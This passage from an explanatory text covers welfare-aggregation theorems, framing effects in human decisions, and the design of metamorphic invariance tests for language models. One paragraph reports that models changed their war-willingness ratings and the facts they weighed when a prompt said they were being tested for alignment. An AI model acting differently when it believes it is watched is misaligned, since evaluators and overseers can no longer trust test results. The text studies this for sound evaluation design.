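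If each person's unit can vary but their zero is fixed, and everyone's welfare is positive, the only possible rule is to rank outcomes by the product of welfares, which gives the same ranking as the geometric mean. The outcomes (u, v) and (ku, v/k) have the same product. Dividing the first person's numbers by u and multiplying the second person's by k/v turns them into (1, k) and (k, 1), which anonymity makes equally good. The ranking ignores changes of unit, so any two outcomes with equal products tie. If one outcome has a larger product, everyone's welfare in it can be reduced by the same factor until the products match. The reduced outcome ties with the other outcome but is worse for everyone than the unreduced one, so the outcome with the larger product ranks higher.

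If each person's zero can vary but everyone shares a unit, the permitted changes are aWᵢ + bᵢ. The outcomes (u, v) and (u + d, v − d) have the same sum. Subtracting u from the first person's numbers and v − d from the second person's turns these outcomes into (0, d) and (d, 0), which tie. By the same reasoning as before, the only possible rule is the sum. With more than two people, both arguments work by changing two people's welfare at a time.

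The sum rule ranks the outcome (1, 10) above (5, 5), since 11 is more than 10, but the product rule ranks (5, 5) higher, since 25 is more than 10. If zeros and units could both vary from person to person, an anonymous ranking would have to put each outcome above the other. Sen's theorem is stronger because it replaces anonymity with the much weaker condition that there is no dictator.

Without anonymity, a ranking could give some people extra weight and still be unaffected by the same changes of scale. The product rule fails if welfare can be negative, since two people at −3 have a product of 9 and would rank above two people at 1. The sum works with negative welfare too, and it satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once everyone's welfare is measured in the same unit.

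The rules a judge can use depend on which welfare comparisons are meaningful. If welfare levels can only be ranked, but can be ranked across people, a judge can still order outcomes by how the worst-off person fares. A judge who wants to add up welfare while giving extra weight to the badly off, for example by summing square roots, needs a meaningful zero as well as a common unit. Under the square-root rule, the outcomes (1, 9) and (4, 4) tie, because 1 + 3 = 2 + 2, but adding 7 to every number puts the first outcome ahead. Nebel (2024) describes a scale with a common zero and unit as the strongest on which anyone could plausibly measure welfare.

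How well people's welfare can be compared depends partly on what welfare is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that comparing people is harder if welfare is a private feeling than if it consists of objective goods. If a prompt explains how to convert one hospital's welfare scores into another's, the judge should convert them. These theorems apply when nobody knows the conversion. A judge that adds the scores anyway is guessing the conversion rate between patients.

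### Groups of unequal size

Suppose 900 of a town's 1,000 people each have a welfare of 6 and the other 100 each have a welfare of 2, on a shared scale. The average is (900 × 6 + 100 × 2) ÷ 1,000 = 5.6. If an analyst averages the two group averages instead, the result is (6 + 2) ÷ 2 = 4, because each member of the small group gets nine times as much weight as each member of the large one. If the analyst split the 900 into nine groups of 100, the average of the ten group averages would be 5.6 again, though nobody's welfare had changed.

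The choice between the two averages can reverse a decision. A policy that took 0.2 from each of the 900 and gave 1 to each of the 100 would lower the average per person from 5.6 to 5.52 but raise the average of the two groups from 4 to 4.4. Helping the people who are worst off is a respectable reason to support the policy, but a judge can do that by giving more weight to people with low welfare, so that the answer doesn't depend on where the district boundaries are.

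Totals and averages per person are safer when the population size is fixed. The total is the average multiplied by the same number under every option, so both rank the options identically. They can rank the options differently if the options lead to different population sizes. Adding 500 people with a welfare of 2 would raise the town's total from 5,600 to 6,600 but lower its average from 5.6 to 4.4.

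Neither statistic is a neutral way to report such a choice. By the average, the town would have been better if the 100 people at 2 had never existed, even if they were glad to be alive. By the total, 60,000 people with a welfare of 0.1 each would be better than the original town, because their welfare adds up to 6,000. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this second kind of result the *repugnant conclusion*.

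The total also depends on where the scale puts zero. If we subtract 3 from everyone's number, the original town has a total of 2,600 and the enlarged one has 2,100, so the total now favours the original. The average favours the original either way. When the population is fixed, shifting everyone's number by the same amount can't change either ranking. When the population varies, anyone who uses the total has to say what zero means, for example a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. The average avoids that question, but being unaffected by more changes of scale doesn't necessarily make it a better guide to what matters. It still faces the objection about the 100 people who, according to the average, would be better off not existing.

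One compromise is to subtract a critical level c from each person's welfare before adding. With c = 1, the 60,000 people score −54,000 and the original town scores 4,600, which avoids the repugnant conclusion in this case. But c has to represent a particular quality of life, so if the scale's unit changes and c stays at 1, the ranking can change.

### When the parts disagree with the whole

Combining groups of people can also reverse a comparison of treatments. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (Dai and Wang, 2025) gives the results of two kidney stone treatments, here called P and Q.

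| Patients | Success with P | Success with Q |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 234 of 270 (87%) | 81 of 87 (93%) |
| Large stones | 55 of 80 (69%) | 192 of 263 (73%) |
| All | 289 of 350 (83%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |

Q did better for both small and large stones, but P did better overall, an example of *Simpson's paradox*. Large stones are harder to treat, and 263 of the 350 patients on Q had them, compared with 80 of the 350 on P. We can remove that imbalance by applying each treatment's success rates for small and large stones to the whole group of 700 patients, of whom 51% had small stones. P would then succeed 78% of the time and Q 83%, almost exactly the reverse of the overall figures.

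In this case the separate rows are the better guide, because a stone's size came before the treatment and affected both the doctor's choice and the chance of success. The same counts could support the opposite conclusion. Suppose doctors had assigned the treatments by lottery and measured the stones only after a week of treatment, and P's patients had more small stones because P shrinks stones. Comparing patients with stones of the same size would hide that benefit, so the overall figures, which favour P, would be the better guide. The table would be identical in both cases, so a judge could not determine from the table alone whether to use the separate rows or the overall figures.

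Always choosing the finest breakdown doesn't work either. Dai and Wang prove that, for any number of factors, there can be data in which adding each factor reverses the conclusion. In their worked example, one treatment leads by 80% to 60% overall, trails in both groups after the first split, leads in all four after the second and trails in all eight after the third.

The overall success rates are a partial summary of the table, so a judge that recommends P from those rates and Q from the full table hasn't broken invariance.

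### Deciding separately or together

Decisions can be grouped too, as in Tversky and Kahneman's paired choices from the previous section. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated these with stakes of a few pounds. People tend to choose A, a sure gain of £2.40, over B, a 25% chance of gaining £10, and D, a 75% chance of losing £10, over C, a sure loss of £7.50. Adding up the outcomes shows what they give up:

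| Pair | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | £2.40 + £0 = +£2.40 | £2.40 − £10 = −£7.60 |
| B and C | £10 − £7.50 = +£2.50 | £0 − £7.50 = −£7.50 |

B and C together amount to A and D plus 10 pence, so B and C dominate, whatever someone's attitude to risk.

Economists call making each decision without regard to the others *narrow bracketing*. People also do it when real money is at stake. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports that when one participant in ten played for real money, 60% chose A and D and 6% chose B and C. In Rabin and Weizsäcker's laboratory, 28% chose A and D for real money, and nobody did when the experimenters listed the four combinations.

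Rabin and Weizsäcker also show that the trap doesn't depend on people being cautious about gains and bold about losses. Suppose a gamble L has average payoff m, and someone would give up as much as p to avoid its risk, so that L is worth m − p to them. Suppose also that if a fixed sum k were added to every payoff, they would give up only q, which is less than p. They would then choose a sure payment slightly above m − p over L and, in a separate choice, the shifted gamble over a sure payment slightly below m + k − q. The opposite choices would have carried the same risk and left them richer by almost p − q, whatever happened.

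So anyone who brackets narrowly is exposed unless the amount they would pay to avoid a gamble stays the same when every payoff shifts by a fixed sum. Among people who maximize expected utility, only those with constant absolute risk aversion meet this condition.

In *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021) define broad bracketing, the alternative to narrow bracketing, as a kind of invariance. A broad bracketer who has the same overall results available ends up with the same one, however those results are divided between decisions. They tested this on online workers who decoded strings of letters. Some workers chose between 15 and 30 strings in total, and others chose between 0 and 15 on top of a compulsory 15. The possible workloads and total payments were the same, but in one comparison workers wanted an average of $2.88 for the extra work under the first description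 and $2.07 under the second. Because the workers only had to do sums as easy as 15 + 15, Fallucchi and Kaufmann conclude that they weren't sensibly saving mental effort.

They also prove that deciding separately and deciding together are guaranteed to agree only if values are additive, meaning that the value of two things together is the sum of their separate values. Few budgets meet this condition. A judge might approve a $2 million health plan for each of ten districts, one at a time, but reject a single $20 million plan covering all ten because it would leave nothing for schools. The judge has failed to add up the plans if every prompt mentioned the other nine. If no prompt mentioned them, the judge couldn't have known, and whoever divided the decision into ten caused the inconsistency.

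## Experiments on people

People's judgments often change with the summary they read, even when simple arithmetic would show that the summaries are equivalent. Psychologists and medical researchers have measured these changes for more than forty years. AI researchers have since given many of the same problems to language models, so the human results are a baseline for the size of any effect in a model. But some of the most striking gaps come from comparing partial summaries, and those gaps don't show a failure of invariance.

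### Lives saved and lives lost

Tversky and Kahneman first gave the disease problem to university students in the United States and Canada. In one group of 152, 72% preferred saving 200 of the 600 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. Another group of 155 read the same options described in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the certain option. Each student saw only one version, so nobody knows which students would have switched. But if the two groups were alike, at least half the students would have chosen the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second.

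Tversky and Kahneman explained the result with *prospect theory*. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life matters less than the one before. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, gives the formula they later fitted to people's choices, in which a gain of x has the value x^0.88 and a loss of x has the value −2.25x^0.88. Saving 200 people is then worth (200/600)^0.88, or 38%, as much as saving 600, which beats a one-third chance of saving 600. Losing 400 people is (400/600)^0.88, or 70%, as bad as losing 600, which is worse than a two-thirds chance of losing 600. The certain option wins in the first version and loses in the second. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which this calculation leaves alone.)

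Later experiments mostly found a smaller effect. Researchers often report its size as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Kühberger's first meta-analysis, in 1998, found a d of 0.31, and an updated one in 2018 found 0.52 after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. The Many Labs project, which pooled its results whether or not they were significant, found 0.60. Kühberger estimates d at about 0.6 for the disease problem, which he compares to raising a success rate from 36% to 64%. Across variations of the task, d ranges from 0.16 to 0.91. In one meta-analysis of problems closely modelled on the original, 63% of people chose the certain gain and 41% the certain loss, less than half the gap found in 1981.

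The COVID-19 pandemic made the problem less hypothetical. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries and found a framing effect of d = 0.69. The effect varied between countries and was slightly larger among people who were more worried about the virus. It was smaller among the 6,946 people who recognized the problem. By contrast, *Online panels in social science research* reports that prior exposure made no difference, although about a quarter of the workers in one of its samples had seen the problem before. Whether prior exposure changes the effect matters for language models, because their training text may contain the problem many times.

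Part of the framing effect depends on what is left out of each option's description, which is why the gap DeKay found shrank from about 24 points to 10 when both options were fully described. His four scenarios were about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The gamble never got more than 48% of choices with either the usual or the complete wording, so a researcher who looked only for a reversal of the majority would have found no framing effect.

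DeKay also made the gap much larger by leaving out more information. With the options translated into the original numbers, only 11% of people gambled when the choice was between "200 people are saved" and "2/3 chance that no people are saved", but 82% did when it was between "400 people die" and "1/3 chance that no people die". Other omissions reversed the effect, making the gamble 41 points more popular in the gain version. Gaps like these are weak evidence about invariance, because the two versions mention different halves of the outcome.

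The 10-point gap between complete descriptions is better evidence. Earlier experiments had usually found no effect with complete descriptions, but most had fewer than 100 participants in those conditions, whereas DeKay had 477. He suggests that "400 people will not be saved" sounds milder than "no people will be saved", even when the description gives all the numbers. A statistical model based on this idea accounted for the remaining gap, though he hadn't specified it before collecting the data. For comparisons with AI, the human baseline is roughly 10 points if the prompt describes every outcome completely and 20 to 25 if it uses the traditional wording.

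Gain and loss wording has less influence on what people do about their own health. Kühberger reports that meta-analyses of persuasive messages, which stress either what people gain by acting or what they lose by not acting, typically find effects of about d = 0.10. *In COVID-19 Health Messaging, Loss Framing Increases Anxiety* (Dorison, Lerner and colleagues, 2022) tested such messages in 84 countries and found that stressing losses made people more anxious but had little or no benefit. In a meta-analysis of 25 food-label studies that Kühberger describes, positive wording improved people's attitudes to a food by d = 0.82 but their intentions by only 0.05.

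### Relative and absolute risk

In *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned 2,978 adults to one of six descriptions of the same drug. They recruited participants online, mainly in North America and Norway, and most were highly educated. Participants imagined that they had high cholesterol and a doctor had offered them statins, to be taken daily at $50 a month. All six descriptions were based on a 6% risk of heart disease over ten years, which statins would cut by 30%. The middle column below gives the benefit in each format, calculated from those two numbers.

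| Format | Benefit | Would take statins |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk reduction | 30% | 74% |
| Absolute risk reduction | 1.8 percentage points | 51% |
| Number needed to treat | about 56 people for ten years | 55% |
| Event rates | 6% down to 4.2% | 53% |
| Tablets needed to prevent one case | about 200,000 | 55% |
| Natural frequencies | 60 in 1,000 down to 42 in 1,000 | 52% |

Carling and colleagues also checked whether the decisions fitted people's values. Before learning how well statins work, participants rated how hard it would be to live with heart disease, the extra cost and the daily pill, each from 0 to 100. Each person's score was the rating for heart disease minus the ratings for the cost and the pill. A high score meant that someone cared much more about avoiding the disease than about the burdens of treatment.

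People with higher scores were more likely to choose statins in all six groups, so values did influence the decision. But the relative format raised acceptance by about 20 percentage points at every score. With the absolute formats, someone a quarter of the way up the range of scores had a predicted 46% chance of choosing statins, and someone three-quarters of the way up had a 63% chance. With the relative format, the lower-scoring person's predicted chance was 66%, so the choice of statistic mattered slightly more than a large difference in values.

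Moore, Derry and colleagues (2008), in *What do we know about communicating risk?*, describe a similar pattern among patients with high blood pressure. Few patients refused treatment when they read its benefit as a relative reduction, but 23% refused when they read it as an absolute reduction, 32% when they read it as the number needed to treat, and 56% when they read it as their own probability of benefiting.

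Neither result shows a failure of invariance unless the people who saw the relative figure also knew the starting risk. Otherwise they had only a partial summary, and someone who guessed a high starting risk would be right to want the drug. In the statin trial, acceptance was similar across the other five formats. Although a benefit of 1.8 points and a total of 200,000 tablets are very different descriptions, acceptance differed by only about 4 points.

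Doctors react to these formats too. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking*, Hagström, Gunnarsson and Rosenfeld (2013) asked Swedish general practitioners at lectures whether they would take medication. Sixty-eight percent said yes if it would halve their risk of dying of cardiovascular disease over ten years, but only 18% said yes if it would raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. In a second pair of questions, 86% said yes to a 33% reduction in risk and 16% said yes to a rise from 97% to 98%.

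These gaps are large, but the comparison is unfair to the doctors because the relative version left out the starting risk. The same doctors answered both versions, the relative one first, so a doctor who said yes and then learned that the starting risk was only 2% had a good reason to switch to no.

A fairer test would give doctors the baseline. *Communicating clinical trial outcomes* (Marcatto, Rolison and Ferrante, 2013) did this with 95 physicians at an Italian hospital. One group read that a new blood-pressure drug had cut deaths over five years from 7.8% to 6.3%. A second group read that it had cut deaths by 20.3%, and a third read the 20.3% figure along with the starting rate of 7.8%. The first and third descriptions are equivalent apart from rounding, since a 20.3% cut from 7.8% leaves 6.2%.

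The physicians rated their willingness to prescribe the drug from −3 to 3. The average was 1.19 with the absolute figures, 1.73 with the relative figure alone and 2.06 with the relative figure and the baseline. Adding the baseline made no statistically significant difference, so the missing information can't explain the gap. The absolute figures and the relative figure with the baseline are equivalent descriptions, yet the ratings differed by a d of about 1.1, well above that of the disease problem. Each group had only about 30 physicians, so the exact size is uncertain, and the physicians may have taken the choice of statistic as a hint about the drug. Still, this is much stronger evidence against invariance than the Swedish result, though the Swedish gap looks more dramatic.

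### Ratios and units

Suppose you win a prize for drawing a red jellybean without looking. One bowl has 1 red bean among 10, and another has 10 among 100. Most people prefer the second bowl, and many still do when it has only 7 red beans, which makes it the worse bet. Psychologists call this *ratio bias*, a tendency to focus too much on the top number in a ratio and too little on the bottom one. *Ratio Bias and Policy Preferences* (Pedersen, 2016) recounts these experiments and then tests whether the bias affects political opinions.

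In one experiment, 1,007 Danes were asked to choose between keeping things as they were and paying more tax so that more young people would finish their education. Every participant read that about 70,000 students were in the ninth grade. Some then read that the policy would cut the share who never finished from 8 to 7 in every 100, and others read that it would cut the number from 5,600 to 4,900. The tax was stated as either 3,000 kroner a year or 250 kroner a month. The table gives the share of participants who supported the policy.

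| Students who never finish | 3,000 kroner a year | 250 kroner a month |
|---|---|---|
| 8 down to 7 in every 100 | 26.8% | 30.2% |
| 5,600 down to 4,900 | 35.7% | 44.3% |

All four descriptions are equivalent, because 1% of 70,000 is 700 and twelve payments of 250 kroner make 3,000. Yet support was 17.5 points higher in the bottom right cell than in the top left one. On average, giving the number of students instead of a percentage added 11.5 points, and quoting the tax by the month instead of by the year added 6. The 17.5-point difference is more than a third of the gap between the far left of Danish politics, where support was 64%, and the far right, where it was 18%. People who said they were good with numbers seemed less affected by how the student figures were presented, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

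This experiment is especially useful for testing AI models because it presents a real tradeoff between money and a social good, includes all the information needed to convert one version into another, and changes the benefit and the cost separately. A judge who always traded tax against education at the same rate would support the policy equally often in all four cells.

In 2011, Pandelaere, Briers and Lembregts described the *unit effect*, which is closely related to ratio bias. A difference looks larger in smaller units because the numbers are bigger. Extending a warranty from 7 years to 9 is the same 29% increase as extending it from 84 months to 108, but a gain of 24 seems like more than a gain of 2. A buyer may therefore be willing to pay more for the longer warranty when the shop gives its length in months.

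Changing from years to months multiplies every figure by 12, so the longer warranty stays longer and the biggest improvement stays biggest. Some conversions don't preserve that order. In 2008 Larrick and Soll described the *miles-per-gallon illusion*, in which people treat equal gains in miles per gallon as equal savings of fuel. The fuel a car saves over a distance D when its efficiency rises from a to b miles per gallon is

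D/a − D/b.

Suppose a city can replace one of two cars, each driven 10,000 miles a year. Replacing the first would raise its efficiency from 10 to 15 miles per gallon, and replacing the second would raise its efficiency from 30 to 50. Replacing the first would save 333 gallons a year (from 1,000 to 667), while replacing the second would save only 133 (from 333 to 200). Yet in miles per gallon, the second improvement looks four times as large. The better choice would be obvious if the city quoted gallons per 100 miles, because the first car would go from 10 to 6.7 and the second from 3.3 to 2.

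The two ways of stating fuel efficiency are equivalent, so a judge who picks a different car when the unit changes has failed a test of invariance. The mistake is in arithmetic, though, and the judge's values may not have changed. If the only goal is to save fuel, this problem has a correct answer, unlike the choice between Danish taxes and education.

### Totals, groups and stages

During the pandemic, governments reported infections both as totals and as rates. Jie (2022), in *Frequency or total number?*, asked online workers, including Americans, to imagine a business trip to a country of one billion people where 100,000 were infected. In one experiment, participants who read the total rated the risk at 49 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who read that the infection rate was 0.0001 rated it at 27. Both groups knew the population, so the summaries were equivalent.

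Many participants had apparently misunderstood the rate. When Jie asked the people who saw "0.0001" how many were infected in total, 68 of 94 got it wrong, and 60 of those guessed too low. Their lower ratings may have been reasonable given their mistaken belief about the country. When the report gave both numbers, the ratings were between 30 and 32, close to those for the rate alone.

The effect was weaker when Jie wrote the rate as "1 in 10,000". Ratings averaged 37 with that wording and 45 with the total, and showing the two together didn't lower the ratings. In another experiment, ratings didn't clearly differ between 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 in 10 million. They rose only when the top number reached 10,000, and the evidence for that rise was fairly weak. People seem to handle ratios better when they can see both numbers and simplify them easily.

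Jie also left out the population in one condition, which made the total a partial summary. The perceived risk wasn't significantly higher than when the population was included, and Jie took this as a sign that people ignore the denominator. But with only about 70 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The estimated effect relative to "1 in 10,000" was d = 0.56 without the population and 0.31 with it.

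Doctors' decisions can also depend on whether they are considering one patient or many. In 1990 Redelmeier and Tversky gave doctors the same medical problems, described either as one patient's case or as a question about a group of comparable patients. For example, the doctors were more willing to order an extra test for the individual than to recommend it for the group. This is inconsistent if the costs and benefits for the group are the sum of those for each patient.

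The two versions may not describe the same situation, as with the ten district health plans in the previous section, because testing thousands of patients could use up money the hospital needs for something else. A doctor may also feel a special duty to the patient in the room. A clean test of invariance would have to keep the doctor's role the same and state the number of patients and the total cost in both versions.

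Tversky and Kahneman found a cleaner failure of invariance by splitting a risk into stages. They asked one group to choose between a 25% chance of winning $30 and a 20% chance of winning $45, and 42% chose the $30 bet. Another group imagined a two-stage game that they had a 75% chance of losing at the first stage. Before the game began, they had to choose whether reaching the second stage would give them $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45. The overall chances were the same as in the first group's bets, since 80% of 25% is 20%, but 74% of the second group chose the $30. One participant in ten played for real money.

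The same thing happened when the outcomes were lives lost. Most people preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100. In a staged version, a disease had a 10% chance of being carried by a dangerous virus. If it was, one programme would lose 75 lives for certain and the other would have an 80% chance of losing 100. The two problems were identical, and the prompt contained every number people needed to see this. But in the staged version they chose as if the dangerous virus were already present, and preferred to risk losing 100.

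## How an invariance test on an AI model is designed

Psychologists usually show each person only one version of a problem, because someone who has answered one version may remember it when answering another. A language model doesn't remember earlier versions if each question starts a new conversation, so a tester can give the same model every version and compare its answers. The tester can use questions that have no answer key, such as "should the city fund this?", because the test only requires a rule for how the answers should relate to each other.

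### Checking a relation between answers

Software engineers call this *metamorphic testing*. Terragni's *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces it to a 1998 report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu, and gives squaring as an example. Even if you don't know the square of a number, you know that its negative has the same square, so a program that returns different results for the two has a fault. A metamorphic relation has the general form

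Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

If two inputs are related by Rᵢ, their outputs must be related by Rₒ. In the city example, Rᵢ means that the two summaries are equivalent, and Rₒ means that the two verdicts match.

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier papers and implemented 36, such as "a paraphrase should get the same answer". They ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 across four language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. The models violated the relation in 18% of tests on average, but the rate ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the relation.

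The researchers examined more than 900 of these violations by hand and found that only about 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a rewritten input that no longer meant the same thing as the original. In one case, software that was supposed to add a spelling mistake turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about its "apitpul". In other cases, both answers were acceptable, but the software comparing them treated them as different.

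Rerunning the tests doesn't remove such errors. Cho and colleagues ran each failed test ten times in total. Only 21% of the real faults recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by bad rewriting. A faulty pair of prompts can therefore produce a stable "framing effect", so a tester has to check that the summaries are equivalent before looking at any answers.

### Building the test for the city programme

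The tester starts with a record of the facts: 1,000,000 residents, 200 deaths a year without the programme, 100 with it, and a yearly cost of $18.25 million. This cost equals exactly 5 cents per resident a day. The slightly higher figure in earlier sections had to be rounded, and a model close to its spending limit could reasonably change its answer because of the difference. If exact conversion isn't possible, the tester should set a rounding rule in advance, as *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) does for its numerical questions.

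The tester then uses templates to turn the record into summaries. The benefit can be "100 of the 200 residents who would otherwise die each year will live" or "each resident's yearly risk of death will fall from 0.02% to 0.01%". The cost can be "$18.25 million a year" or "5 cents per resident a day". Every prompt also states the population, so the four combinations are equivalent. As in Pedersen's experiment on Danish taxes, the tester can measure the effect of each change separately. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to make 2,880 prompts from 240 scenarios about medicine, money, careers and law.

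A second program checks each summary by extracting its numbers and converting them back to the units used in the record. In the city example, 0.02% of 1,000,000 is 200 deaths, and 5 cents × 365 × 1,000,000 is $18.25 million. The tester fixes or discards any summary whose converted numbers don't match the record.

The wording also needs checking for changes in meaning. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) used a classifier to estimate the probability that the original text implies the rewrite and the probability that the rewrite implies the original, then kept the lower estimate. They needed both directions because a rewrite that drops a fact still follows from the original. But the classifier scored a film review 0.74 out of 1 after "good" had replaced "superb", so software shouldn't be the only check. In Zhang and colleagues'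 study, two people also reviewed every scenario for differences in facts or tone.

If a coin flip determined the wording, the prompt should also include this fact so that the model has no reason to read the wording as a hint.

Each prompt should go to the model in a new session. If one conversation contained two summaries, the model could match its second answer to its first and hide an effect that would appear when a user supplied only one. The tester should also vary the order and labels of the options. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". With "fund" printed first or second and labelled A or B, the four summaries become 16 prompts. Ten runs of each make 160 requests for this scenario.

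The repeated runs measure how much the model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) treats the unchanged prompt as a separate condition for this reason. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against setting the temperature to zero instead. At zero, a model should always give its more likely answer, so a change of wording that moved the probability of "fund" from 51% to 49% would look like a reversal, while one that moved it from 95% to 55% would not show up at all. If the model answers in one word without reasoning and the company reveals the model's probabilities, the tester can use those and skip the repeated runs.

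The tester should also record the model's version and how much reasoning the model actually wrote. In Huang's *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning in 99.1% of requests at its "low" reasoning setting, so it would be wrong to report those results as the effect of reasoning.

### Measuring the change

If the model can answer "fund", "reject" or "unsure", and can also rate the programme or name the most it would pay, four measures are useful.

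| Measure | Calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of changed answers | cases with different answers ÷ all cases | includes repeat variation |
| Share of full reversals | cases that switch between "fund" and "reject" ÷ all cases | ignores moves to or from "unsure" |
| Signed shift | average rating under one summary minus average under the other | opposite shifts cancel out |
| Ratio of exchange rates | value per life under one summary ÷ value per life under the other | requires a price from the model |

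Zhang and colleagues use versions of the first three. The share of changed answers means little until the tester compares it with repeat variation. Let p and q again be the probabilities that the model answers "fund" rather than "reject" under the two summaries. Answers drawn from different summaries disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and answers drawn from the same summary with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average disagreement within summaries from the disagreement between them gives

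p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)².

This excess is zero when the two probabilities are equal. For the earlier model, with probabilities of 95% and 75%, the excess is only 4 percentage points even though the shift is 20, so the tester should report the shift as well. In a part of Zhang and colleagues' study that repeated each prompt, answers disagreed 34% of the time between gain and loss wording and 7% of the time within the same wording. That gap is far too large to be explained by variation between repeats.

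For exchange rates, the answers under two summaries can be compared as a ratio. The judge from the first section valued a life at $300,000 when asked about the city's budget and at $1 million when asked about each resident's share, a ratio of 3.3. In a second scenario, the same change of wording might have the opposite effect, giving a ratio of 0.3. The ordinary average of the two ratios is 1.8, which wrongly suggests an overall shift. The average of their logarithms is zero, which corresponds to a ratio of 1, and this result doesn't depend on which summary's value is the numerator.

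### How many cases are enough

Suppose the tester wants to tell a model that funds 50% of programmes under one summary from a model that funds 60% under another. A common standard is 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% chance of a false positive if there is no difference. The number of independent cases needed for each summary is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 385.

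The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-positive rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Slightly different approximations give sample sizes up to 388, so about 390 is a safe target. Halving the difference to 5 points would roughly quadruple the required sample size.

These cases have to be different scenarios. If the tester ran the city programme 390 times under each summary, the result would be a precise estimate for the city programme and almost no information about other decisions. The model might have an unusual reaction to "0.01%", for example, and every run would repeat it. With K runs per scenario, the variance is larger than it would be for independent cases by a factor of

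1 + (K − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If the tester uses 39 scenarios with ten runs each and ρ is 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the 390 runs are worth about 71 independent cases. In a study of computer programming, *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), the factor for 13 runs per task was between 2.4 and 12.4. In the worst case, 13 runs were worth barely more than one.

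Huang made 1.35 million requests but calculated his margins of error from at most 18 moral dilemmas. The requests made the estimates for those dilemmas very stable but couldn't make up for the small number of dilemmas.

Giving every scenario to the model under both summaries makes the test more efficient, because some programmes are more attractive than others however anyone describes them, and the comparison removes that difference. Miller gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, which also works for two summaries f and g:

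n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_f²/K + σ_g²/K) ÷ δ².

Here δ is the shift the tester wants to detect, ω² is how much the true shift varies between scenarios, and the two σ² terms are the average variance between runs. With ω² = 1/12, both σ² terms at 1/6 and δ = 0.1, the tester needs about 330 scenarios with one run under each summary, or about 90 with ten runs under each. More runs can't bring the number of scenarios needed below about 65, because they don't reduce the variation between scenarios.

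### When the judgment should change

A model that always outputs "fund" would pass every test so far, so the tester also needs a test in which the facts change. In one version the programme saves 10 people instead of 100, and in another it costs $182.5 million, or 50 cents per resident a day. A sensible judge should be less willing to fund either version. The tester should make these changes in every summary, since a model might respond to the number of lives when the prompt gives a count but not when it gives a risk.

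*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) provides a template for an invariance test. Twenty models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompts set each of five facts, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, to either high or low. Each model judged all 32 combinations ten times, so Chupilkin could calculate how much each fact affected its ratings.

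He then repeated the experiment with an extra sentence saying "You are tested for alignment with human values". Average willingness fell by 13 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's average fell from 27 to 0.06, so its ratings were almost zero whatever the facts were. An invariance test with that sentence in the prompt would have made the model seem almost perfectly invariant. The sentence also changed which facts mattered. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models in the original experiment, but civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 of them after the sentence was added. The prompt in an invariance test should therefore not tell the model that it is being tested.

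The companion test also provides a scale that makes framing effects easier to interpret. If a change of wording moves approval by 8 points and a tenfold change in lives saved moves it by 16, the wording has half the effect of the tenfold change in lives saved.

A milder version of the constant-answer problem occurs when every case is too easy. At $18.25 million, the programme costs $182,500 per life. The judge that values a life at $300,000 under one summary and $1 million under the other would fund it both times, so the test would miss a threefold difference in exchange rates. At $36.5 million, or $365,000 per life, the judge would fund it only under the summary that leads to the higher value. The tester should include several prices, especially ones at which the model is undecided.

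Huang found that this problem affects how we should read real results. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning and Gemini 3 Flash both showed almost no overall tendency towards "yes" or "no". GPT-5.4-mini was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so it had many chances to show a tendency. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, and Huang's statistical model suggested that Gemini had two sizeable biases in opposite directions.

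### A false alarm over "yes" and "no"

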